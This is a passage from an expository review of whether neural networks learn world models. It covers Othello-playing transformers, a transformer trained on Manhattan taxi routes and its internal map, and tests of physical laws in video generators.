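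Cao and colleagues could also tell legal moves from illegal ones with linear probes. This alone is weak evidence that the network learned the rules, because it has to predict legal moves anyway. The probes' ability to separate three kinds of illegal move is more informative. These were moves onto a filled square, moves onto an empty square where the disc would trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. It is still unclear whether the network uses these distinctions, since Cao and colleagues left editing experiments for later work.

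### Random games and expert games

The training games affect what a network learns about Othello. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Othello-GPT on roughly 110,000 championship games. Its moves were illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games.

The two networks also used the board differently. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and found that the predictions of the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made a move legal. The championship network's predictions depended on many other discs as well, which makes sense because it was predicting the moves of experts, who consider the whole position.

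Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study that found a sharper contrast between networks trained on championship games and on random games. The network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of the championship network's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Expert games contain only a narrow range of positions, so patterns specific to those positions can predict them well.

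The amount of training data matters too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With more than 20 million random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 20,000 games and no earlier training on text, the rate was between 24% and 38%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even those trained on the most data had error rates of about 3–6%.

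Yuan and Søgaard then used a linear map to align the internal activity of different models and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They present this as stronger evidence than probes provide that such models learn the board. It seems weaker, because the method compares the models with one another and not with a board, so two models that had learned the same local rules could match just as well. The models they compared were also the ones trained on 20,000 games, which still made many illegal moves. Their experiments do show that models with designs other than Othello-GPT's can predict moves almost perfectly.

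### One network and two sets of rules

When a network has seen only one game, experimenters have little chance of separating its model of the board from its model of the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) therefore trained networks on pairs of games. They define a game by its starting board and its rules for which moves are legal and how each move changes the board.

In one variant, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. If a move traps four discs in a row, ordinary Othello flips all four, while the variant flips the first and last. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards, and the network can't always determine which game the moves come from.

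The network used largely the same representation of the board for both games. Edits based on one game's probes changed the predictions for the other game almost as well as edits based on that game's own probes. The network also computed a separate signal on squares where the two games differed. The fourth layer produced most of this signal, and one attention head in the fifth layer passed it on.

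The researchers tested the signal on sequences of moves that both games allowed. Among next moves that only one game allowed, the network gave 48% of the probability to those allowed in ordinary Othello. Strengthening the signal in one direction raised this share to 68%, and in the other direction lowered it to 1%. Editing a different attention head in the same layer had no such effect.

A small part of the network controls which update rule its predictions follow, which is closer to a model of the transition rule than anything researchers have found in the original Othello-GPT. But a switch between two sets of local rules could have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the network stores either rule compactly.

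A second variant removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and has a different starting position and different legal moves. By the tenth move, only about 19 in 20 million lists of moves are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello. On these shared lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. With the first variant, where many lists could have come from either game, the network kept track of both boards. It seems to have represented a second board only when the training data made this useful.

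### Scoring what carries over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on small artificial tasks, to Othello and to a simpler world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The agent starts at the first position. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't go past either end. The network's only input is the list of steps.

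Each task gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the network on 100 examples and then have it label other lists. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third position, so they should get the same label in every task. "Right" leads to the second position, so across many tasks its label should match theirs only about half the time.

Two scores measure this. If *m*_D(*x*) is the network's label for list *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, then before rescaling

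respecting state = P( *m*_D(*x*₁) = *m*_D(*x*₂) | same state),

distinguishing state = 1 − P( *m*_D(*x*₁) = *m*_D(*x*₂) | different states).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A good network needs to do well on both, because one that labels every input 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states at all.

The table gives scores for a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The "pretrained" networks had first learned to predict moves, while the "untrained" ones started the tasks with random weights.

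| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the line, pretraining clearly helped the LSTM. It made the transformer better at respecting state but slightly worse at distinguishing states. Both networks scored higher on shorter lines. On Othello, the pretrained transformer did no better than the untrained one at respecting state and much worse at distinguishing states, even though 99.9% of its first-choice moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

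That conclusion goes too far, because pretraining helped a great deal on some of their own tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at saying which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% at saying whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board.

The difference may come from the labels, since two boards that differ by one disc have unrelated labels in the scored tasks. A network that represents the board well may still give similar boards the same label, which lowers its score for distinguishing states. The test boards all came from rearrangements of one set of opening moves, so many of them must have been similar. In the disc-counting task, by contrast, similar boards usually have the same answer.

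The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the network gets. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing states. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The scores describe how a network learns under particular conditions and do not directly measure whether it contains a representation of the board.

### Wrong boards that give the right moves

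Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba, another kind of pretrained network, to write out the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true board.

This is possible because many discs have no effect on the next move. After black opens with C5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. A board that left out the disc on C5 would allow the same three moves, so the mistake would not affect the prediction.

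To test whether networks group boards in this way, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states by whether two different boards had the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves but only 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves, so it was more likely to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. All five kinds of network they tested showed this pattern.

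It also appeared on the line, where the three middle positions all allow the same steps. But those positions are not equivalent, because two steps to the right lead to the end of the line from the third position but not from the second. A network that treated them as the same would soon predict an impossible step, so it has to keep some record of the difference even while the next step doesn't depend on it.

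*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this grouping to how the network learns. Training can teach the network to represent a square for three reasons. Representing the square may help it predict the next move. It may help with later moves, whose calculations can draw on the network's earlier activity. Or the network may have learned to represent the square in other positions, where it did matter, and the same weights represent it here too.

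The first source doesn't help the network represent squares that don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to the network's representation of the board. For squares that affected the next move, the first source's contribution was clearly positive (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale). For the other squares, it was indistinguishable from zero (−4.7 to 2.7). The other two sources still helped with those squares, so the network represented them, but less accurately.

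The network's board is therefore most accurate where the training objective directly rewards accuracy, as the training-conditions view predicts.

### Whether parallel local rules are the best available solution

An eight-layer transformer may not have a much better option than the A4 neuron, even though the neuron looks like a poor substitute for the rules of Othello. Which discs the 30th move flips depends on the discs' colours after the 29th, which depend on the 28th, and so on. As with a running parity, each update takes at least one layer, and Nanda and colleagues note that a full game would need about 60 layers.

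The method of combining instructions in pairs works for parity but is hard to apply to Othello, because it has to keep track of what a group of moves would do to every possible state. Parity has two states, whereas 64 squares with three possibilities each can be arranged in 3⁶⁴ ways, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. A network of this depth may not be able to do much better than adding up many imperfect clues in parallel.

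Even an exact rule would look like a collection of local rules inside such a network, because checking every square at once requires a separate check for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. An Othello board has 960 such patterns for its 60 playable squares, and the neuron for F2, F3 and F4 detects one of them. A few lines of code could generate all 960, and a network that detected them all would find every legal move on every board without having any single component for the general rule.

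This objection works better for how the network finds legal moves than for how it works out the board. The neurons that find legal moves resemble entries in that list, and the edits to impossible boards suggest that together they apply the rule very accurately. The A4 neuron doesn't match the flipping rule exactly, because it doesn't check who owned B4 and C4 or whether a disc at the far end completes the trap. So the network seems to find legal moves with something close to the governing rule, written out case by case, but to work out the board with approximate rules that correct one another.

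Depth is probably not the only reason. A recurrent network can carry a board it has already computed from one move to the next, yet in Vafa and colleagues' Othello tests, the pretrained LSTM's predictions followed the board state less closely than the transformer's. However, those tests measure learning on new tasks and don't show how either network computes the board.

Testing on longer strings could show whether a network learned the flip rule for parity or stored a list. A similar test on a larger board wouldn't work for Othello-GPT, because the network has no symbols for the new squares. An experimenter could instead remove every training game in which a move traps discs along one diagonal, then test the network on games where this happens. A network with one rule for all lines should flip those discs correctly, while a network with a separate rule for each line would have had no chance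 to learn the rule for that diagonal.

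## Whether wrong turns in Manhattan show that the map is missing

Othello-GPT makes almost perfect moves and has an accurate representation of the board inside the network. A network trained on routes through Manhattan is harder to interpret because it gives legal directions on ordinary rides but often fails on unusual ones. In 2024, researchers concluded from its mistakes that it had no coherent map of the city. In 2026, another group examined the same network's internal activity and found a detailed map.

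### Three kinds of route

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A taxi route in the data consists of a starting point, a destination, a list of moves such as N, NW, E, and a stop symbol. The state is the taxi's current intersection and destination, and the transition rule specifies which intersection each move leads to. No short law generates all of Manhattan's streets, so a network has to learn something close to a long table of where each move leads from each intersection.

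The researchers trained transformers to predict the next move on shortest paths, on shortest paths under simulated traffic, or on random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, 96–99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. A test has to check more than one move ahead to detect such a program.

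### Two routes to the same corner

The compression test uses two routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after *s*₁. The pair passes if

*m*(*a*ᵢ | *s*₂, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁) > 0.01

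for every move *a*ᵢ in every continuation, where *m* is the probability that the network gives the move after *s*₂.

The distinction test compares two routes that end in different states. The researchers found short continuations that are legal after the first route but illegal after the second, and measured how many of these the network also allowed only after the first.

The detour test sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one, then checked whether the whole route was still valid.

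| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths in traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

When the researchers forced the random-walk network to make the legal move it rated least likely on three-quarters of its moves, its success rate fell to 51%. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as surprised that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The table shows such a collapse only in the networks trained on shortest paths.

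Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's outputs implied. They sampled 6,400 routes between random points and added the streets that each route used. When a move matched no real street, their program added a false street to whichever nearby intersection let the route continue legally for the longest time. The resulting map had flyovers above other streets and streets with impossible orientations.

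As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random mistakes in copying from a good map. But the control doesn't rule out that the network has the right map and misplaces the taxi on it. Such a network would choose moves that are legal at some other corner, so its errors would not be random.

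### A map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a direction *u*ᵥ in the activity. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. In the 18th of 48 layers, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections on rides not used to compute the averages.

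This result alone adds little, because Vafa and colleagues had already read the position with a probe that was 99% accurate. The interventions are more informative. Suppose the taxi is at X, one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers edit the activity *h* to indicate T, one block east of the destination:

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5*u*_T − 1.5*u*_X.

If the network uses this position, it should now choose west. In 200 such tests, it chose the move that fitted the edited position 93% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections. In a larger set of tests, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

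A map also has to show where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing one intersection into the network's activity, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. TaxiGPT therefore represents the transition rule as well as the state, so it has a world model in both senses.

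The evidence that networks use the streets is less consistent than the evidence that they use the position. In a smaller network, the top-five score on the insertion test fell from 59% to 32% later in training, while the street probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the test's artificial inputs suit some networks badly, so they count success on it as evidence for a street map but treat failure as inconclusive.

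TaxiGPT tracks the taxi's position using its own record of earlier positions. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information from all past steps lowered the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing it from all but the last six steps lowered accuracy only to 91.7%.

A separate signal, the "goal compass", encodes the direction of the destination. The researchers could read this direction with a median error of 18°, and when they changed the signal, the taxi went in the direction they chose. When they removed the signal, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips (18 to 32 moves) that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. Staying on the streets and reaching a destination therefore depend on different parts of the network's activity.

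### How a wrong intersection takes over

Each layer's activity consists of 1,600 numbers, so 4,516 intersection directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that superposition makes the features interfere with one another. In TaxiGPT, 90% of the variation among the intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°. At that angle, a signal for one intersection also registers for its neighbour at about cos 48° = 0.67 of its strength.

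An illegal move can then arise in four steps:

1. Early in a ride, the signal for the true intersection might have a strength of 500. The neighbouring direction registers 335, so the true intersection leads by 165.
2. Later, the signal weakens to 250. The neighbour registers 168, and the lead shrinks to 82.
3. Other activity in the same dimensions acts as noise. If it adds 100 more to the neighbour than to the true intersection, the neighbour takes the lead. The same noise would have made no difference in step 1.
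4. The network now favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and some of them are illegal where the taxi really is.

The signal is weaker when the destination is far away. Changing only the destination in the input from a near one to a distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases. Noise grows with the number of moves taken. The signal normally grows too, but it drops sharply if the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves.

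Training almost never included this situation. In ordinary rides, only 0.1% of steps came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. In rides like those used to reconstruct the map, whose endpoints were typically 32 moves apart instead of 9, 5.4% of steps did, and those steps produced 57% of the rides' illegal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what had gone wrong, then removed the noise and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell.

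| What went wrong | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with a similar direction took the lead | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection led, but others still added support for illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| An intersection with an unrelated direction took the lead | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for stopping early appeared, along with extra noise | 16% | 74% |

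In most of the remaining cases, the network had assigned illegal moves almost no probability, but random sampling picked one anyway.

### Why many slips stay hidden

A wrong intersection often takes the lead without causing an illegal move. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, much as networks trained on Othello tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. The intersections form 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of intersections have a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. A wrong intersection that takes the lead is therefore likely to allow the same moves as the true one. When the slip was harmless, the two typically allowed exactly the same moves. In the cases in the table's first row, the overlap was typically only a third.

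The record of past positions then helps the network find the right intersection again, which happens within five moves after about 68% of slips. On long rides, TaxiGPT ranked the wrong intersection first at 1.5% of steps, which would average one or two steps in a ride of 99 moves. But only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal move, so counting illegal moves misses many of the times the network misplaces the taxi.

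The grouping appears early in training. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through 300,000 training updates. After 3,000 updates, it represented the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of intersections from its activity. The network seems to have learned the type of intersection the taxi was at before it learned the specific intersection.

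### Repairing the position signal

If TaxiGPT has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position, supplying the right position should reduce its errors. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction that represents the taxi's true intersection to the activity in the model's 11th layer.

| Test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
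| Rides with forced detours that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair prevented about two-thirds of the illegal rides, which is strong evidence that the map was usable. But it closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on detours and about a third of the gap on compression. A weak position signal therefore explains part of those failures, but the repair doesn't show that it explains all of them. Some detour rides also fail because the network stops at the wrong place without making an illegal move.

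The low compression score also did not mean that the network confused the two routes' endpoints. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away.

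The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 predictions, and a single prediction below the threshold fails the pair. If each prediction had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, more than half of all pairs would fail.

### Having a map and using it

An agent can take wrong turns because its map is wrong, or because its map is right but it has the wrong position on it. Failed behaviour therefore doesn't show that a representation is absent. *Agentic Large Language Models* relates this to a distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. For example, a child may understand that other people can hold false beliefs but fail a test of this understanding because the wording of the question confuses her.

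This distinction could excuse any failure unless its use is constrained. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can still have reason to attribute a capacity after a failure if another plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the capacity's absence does. Beckmann and colleagues meet this standard for many of TaxiGPT's errors, because they found the map with separate tests and reduced the errors by repairing the position signal.

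Someone could reply that a map is of limited value if the network can't use it reliably in new conditions. Vafa and colleagues define success by outputs, so a network recovers the map only if it can produce every legal route and no illegal one. TaxiGPT fails by that definition, even if it contains an accurate map. An accurate map inside the network also doesn't help a passenger who is taken on a long detour.

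Ashesh Rambachan, one of the 2024 researchers, told MIT that coherent world models matter if scientists want to use such networks to make discoveries. An accurate internal map could help even if the network uses it unreliably, because scientists might extract it. But Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to find this one, because they computed the averages using the taxi's true intersection at every step. Scientists studying an unknown system would not have that information.

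Some representations are even less useful than TaxiGPT's map. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave language models a random walk over a grid with an unrelated word naming each position. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule such as "move two steps down" and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The open models reached only about 40% accuracy even on the easier grids. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so difficulty in learning the rule doesn't fully explain the failures.

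Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response. TaxiGPT's map is not inert, because editing the position changes the route. The diagnosis also suggests that TaxiGPT may mainly need practice on long rides that are still far from their destinations, whereas a network without a map would need to learn the streets. Beckmann and colleagues suggest such training but did not test it.

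### Networks trained on other routes

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on all three of the 2024 networks, and the finding does not extend to those trained on shortest paths.

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Intersections where edits usually work | Next intersection read by probe | Long rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
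| Shortest paths in traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The conclusion from 2024 seems largely right for the first two networks. Both have a goal compass, with errors of 23° to 26°, so they may rely more on heading towards the destination than on a detailed map. In a separate test, a linear probe read the position from the shortest-path network with 92% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time.

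The difference seems to come mainly from the kind of route used in training, as the training-conditions view predicts. Network size and the amount of training don't explain it, because the traffic network has the same design as TaxiGPT and processed more data (8.4 billion symbols, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion). Random walks include turns that no efficient driver would take, so they show the network what follows from many more moves. The same 2024 study found the contrast in Othello described earlier, with compression scores of 0.98 for training on random games and 0.00 for training on championship games.

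More training and a different objective can also make a network use its map more reliably. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. With random detours 75% of the time, 85% of the ordinary network's routes were valid, compared with 95% for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal activity from its current activity and the next move.

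When Beckmann and colleagues forced the least likely legal moves instead, the two networks were only one percentage point apart. Intersections could be read from both networks about as well as from TaxiGPT, but a wrong intersection ranked above the correct one less often than in TaxiGPT, at 0.56% of steps in the ordinary network and 0.24% in the other. Their better performance therefore seems to come from tracking the taxi more reliably rather than from having a better map.

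All these networks learned a single city. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a million small grids, each with new random names, so memorising one map could not help. A network trained to predict random walks on 4 × 4 grids predicted valid next steps on 5 × 5 grids with 98.3% accuracy. On longer loops, the layers from the eighth of 12 onwards did not depend on the record of past directions, which suggests that the network had computed a position by then.

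A network trained to produce shortest paths performed its own task perfectly but found only 3.6% of paths from one edge of a 5 × 5 grid to the other. It also depended on the past directions in every layer. The two networks had different tasks as well as different routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes. Further training with random walks as input raised the shortest-path network's average accuracy on 5 × 5 grids to 42%, but it still depended on the past directions in every layer.

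## Whether video and language models find physical laws

TaxiGPT's routes went wrong mostly because it lost track of the taxi, even though it had a good map. Video generators, networks that turn a still image, a text description or both into a clip, can fail in a similar way. A generated ball may fall wrongly because the network hasn't learned how things fall, or because it has misjudged how fast the ball was already moving. A separate question is whether language-model agents can work out an unfamiliar law by running experiments and reasoning about the results.

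### Copying the nearest training case

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws by training them on simulated two-dimensional scenes that follow simple laws of motion. The models predicted well inside the training range. Outside it, they imitated the nearest training case, matching cases by colour first, then by size, velocity and shape.

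Suppose a network is trained on balls moving at between 2 and 4 units per second, then given a ball moving at 1. It will continue the motion at 1 if it has learned that free objects keep their speed, but will speed the ball up to about 2 if it copies the most similar training example. If a network that copies gives color more weight than shape, then after training on red balls and blue squares it should treat a blue ball more like a blue square than like a red ball.

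This fits the local-rules view, and a milder version of that view is still common. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A network could still have learned a law that it follows only approximately, so a more useful test is whether the motion it generates changes as the law requires when conditions change.

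### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues ran such a test on six video generators in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026). (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied Othello.) The generators had already learned from large collections of ordinary video, and the researchers trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each generator received the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and had to produce 12 seconds of video. The training score measured only how well the generator reconstructed the clips, and included no law of motion.

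The lamp's angle θ follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(*u*″/*L*) cos θ,

where *u* is the ceiling's position, *L* is the lamp's effective length, ω² = *g*/*L*, and ζ is a small amount of damping. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the lamp takes the same time to complete a swing whatever its size. For larger swings, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ. The pull back towards the centre is then weaker than in the small-swing approximation, so the swing takes longer:

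*T*(θ₀) = *T*₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …),

with the starting angle θ₀ in radians. A lamp with an effective length of one metre takes about 2.01 seconds per swing from 10° and 2.15 seconds from 60°.

Most of the networks learned this slowing even though it accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training. Most of that 0.74% came from the 1% of two-second stretches in which the lamp swung beyond 45°.

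| What the network had to reproduce | Networks that did |
|---|---|
| Strongest swing when the shaking matches the lamp's natural frequency | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along a circular arc, as a rigid rod requires | 5 of 6 |
| Slower large swings, after seeing 2 seconds of real swinging | 5 of 6 |
| Slower large swings, from a single frame | 1 of 6 |

The networks might have copied the period from the two seconds of video they saw. To check, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its size. If the networks had been copying, they would no longer have predicted that larger swings take longer. This slowing fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the correct amount.

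The results also count against nearest-case imitation. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A network that copied the nearest training case would make these lamps swing as if they were 0.81 or 1.51 metres long, an error in length of 14–17%. Wan 2.2, the most accurate of the six generators, produced motion whose best-fitting length was typically within 6.3% of the true length and was outside the training range in every test. In scenes with two or three different lamps, each lamp swung at its own period, although every training clip had shown only one lamp.

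Earlier training on ordinary video seems to explain much of the difference from Kang and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues trained two further networks on the lamp clips without this earlier training. These networks fitted the motion about twice as accurately as Wan and reproduced the slower large swings when they saw two seconds of video. But their lamps went beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, and they merged a scene of three lamps into one central object. This supports the training-conditions view, but the two networks were also much smaller than Wan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier training.

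Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, "whatever its form inside the model". Their evidence therefore supports the claim about behaviour, including for some cases outside the training range. They did not use probes or interventions to examine how the networks compute the motion, so it could come from one compact computation or from many local rules working together.

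### Why a wrong video need not mean a missing law

HunyuanVideo 1.5 shows how a network can learn a physical law and still produce a wrong video. Given one frame of a lamp at 60°, it left the lamp motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of a physically correct swing that ended in the same position, it made the lamp swing immediately, and larger swings took longer, as physics predicts.

The equation of motion requires a position and a velocity, but a single frame shows only the position. The network had to treat the lamp as starting from rest at an angle where no training clip had shown it at rest. It therefore failed to set up the right state, although it could apply the law once it had that state.

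A network can also lose information about the state partway through a video. These generators produced two seconds at a time, starting each new stretch from the last two seconds of their own output. Starting from the true frames instead reduced the horizontal error after the first stretch by 61–76%.

Good average accuracy can also hide a model's failure to learn a law. Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it lands. In the videos Wan generated, the block lost at most 31% as much speed as it should have. Giving Wan true frames reduced the overall position error by about a fifth, but the block's loss of speed was still less than half the correct amount. The researchers suggest that an impact is harder to learn than the slowing of a large swing because an impact lasts only a moment, while the slowing acts throughout every cycle.

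### Gravity set by a random number

A generated video can also follow the right kind of law with the wrong constant. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three older open video generators without training them further. In one test, they gave a generator a picture of a disk and a text description of the gravity, such as that of the Moon or Jupiter. They then tracked the disk in the resulting clip and fitted a parabola to its fall to calculate the implied gravity.

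They requested values from 1.6 to 25 m/s² and treated 5 to 15 as the familiar range. For a request of 25, a generator that copies the nearest familiar case should produce a clip with gravity of about 15. One that falls back on a single default should produce gravity closer to that default, such as Earth's 9.8.

Gravity in clips from CogVideoX-5B depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts, and not on the gravity requested. One seed gave about 11.4 for every request in the familiar range, and another gave about 7.1. The same pattern continued outside that range. Averaging over seeds would hide this, because the mean of the two values is 9.25, which looks like a default close to Earth's gravity even though neither seed produced it.

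Only eight of the 18 combinations of a generator and a physical quantity had enough data for a comparison. In the other ten, no clip contained motion the researchers could fit. Both explanations failed in all eight, and the evidence for control by the seed was strong in five.

The result does not overturn Kang and colleagues' finding either. That team chose its own training data, so it knew which training case was nearest, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban had to guess which values were familiar to the generator. Most of Khanbayov and Kurban's tests also measured whether a written request controls the motion. When the disk follows a clean parabola, its motion has the right form for constant gravity. The generator may have learned that falling objects accelerate steadily without learning to connect the word "Jupiter" with a larger acceleration.

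### Scores on broader physics tests

Some benchmarks compare generated videos with recordings of real experiments. The original Physics-IQ benchmark used 66 experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, and scored how closely a generator's continuation matched what happened. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the mistakes the original benchmark recorded might not have been about physics. More than a third of the prompts were unclear. The duck prompt did not indicate the ball's speed, so a video in which the ball stopped early was a reasonable continuation. About 30% of the recordings also contained irrelevant movement that affected the score.

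Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed how the scores were combined. Wan 2.2 then fell from first to third among six generators, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. The rankings before and after these changes had a correlation of only 0.46 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings).

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for reference recordings by measuring relationships that hold whatever the scale of the video. If someone throws a ball at 45° with speed *v*, it rises to a height of *v*²/4*g* and lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*. The height is therefore a quarter of the distance for any speed and any strength of gravity. A clip with the wrong gravity can pass this test, so the test checks the form of the law separately from the value of *g*.

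They tested eight generators on 40 tasks, with 1,280 videos in all. Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX 1.5 came last with 18.81. The results varied greatly by task:

- All eight generators scored above 93 on the levels of water in connected vessels.
- On free fall, every video passed the check that the scene stayed visible and coherent, but the average score was only 26.61.
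- On melting ice with a stone inside, the average was 3.45, and no generator scored any points for physics.

Simulated videos that obeyed the laws averaged 97.53 for physics, so measurement errors probably don't explain most of the low scores. But visual consistency makes up 15% of the overall score, and a video that fails the consistency check gets no credit for physics, so the overall score is not the share of laws that a generator has learned. Wan 2.2 scored only 35.66, yet the same network followed the lamp's equation closely after training on 5,206 clips. The benchmark measures what a generator produces from a picture and a prompt, which can be much worse than what it produces after a little relevant training.

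### Applying, inferring and absorbing a law

The best language models now do well on many tests of known physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that they answer more than 90% of questions correctly on GPQA, a graduate-level test of physics, chemistry and biology on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65–74%. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own.

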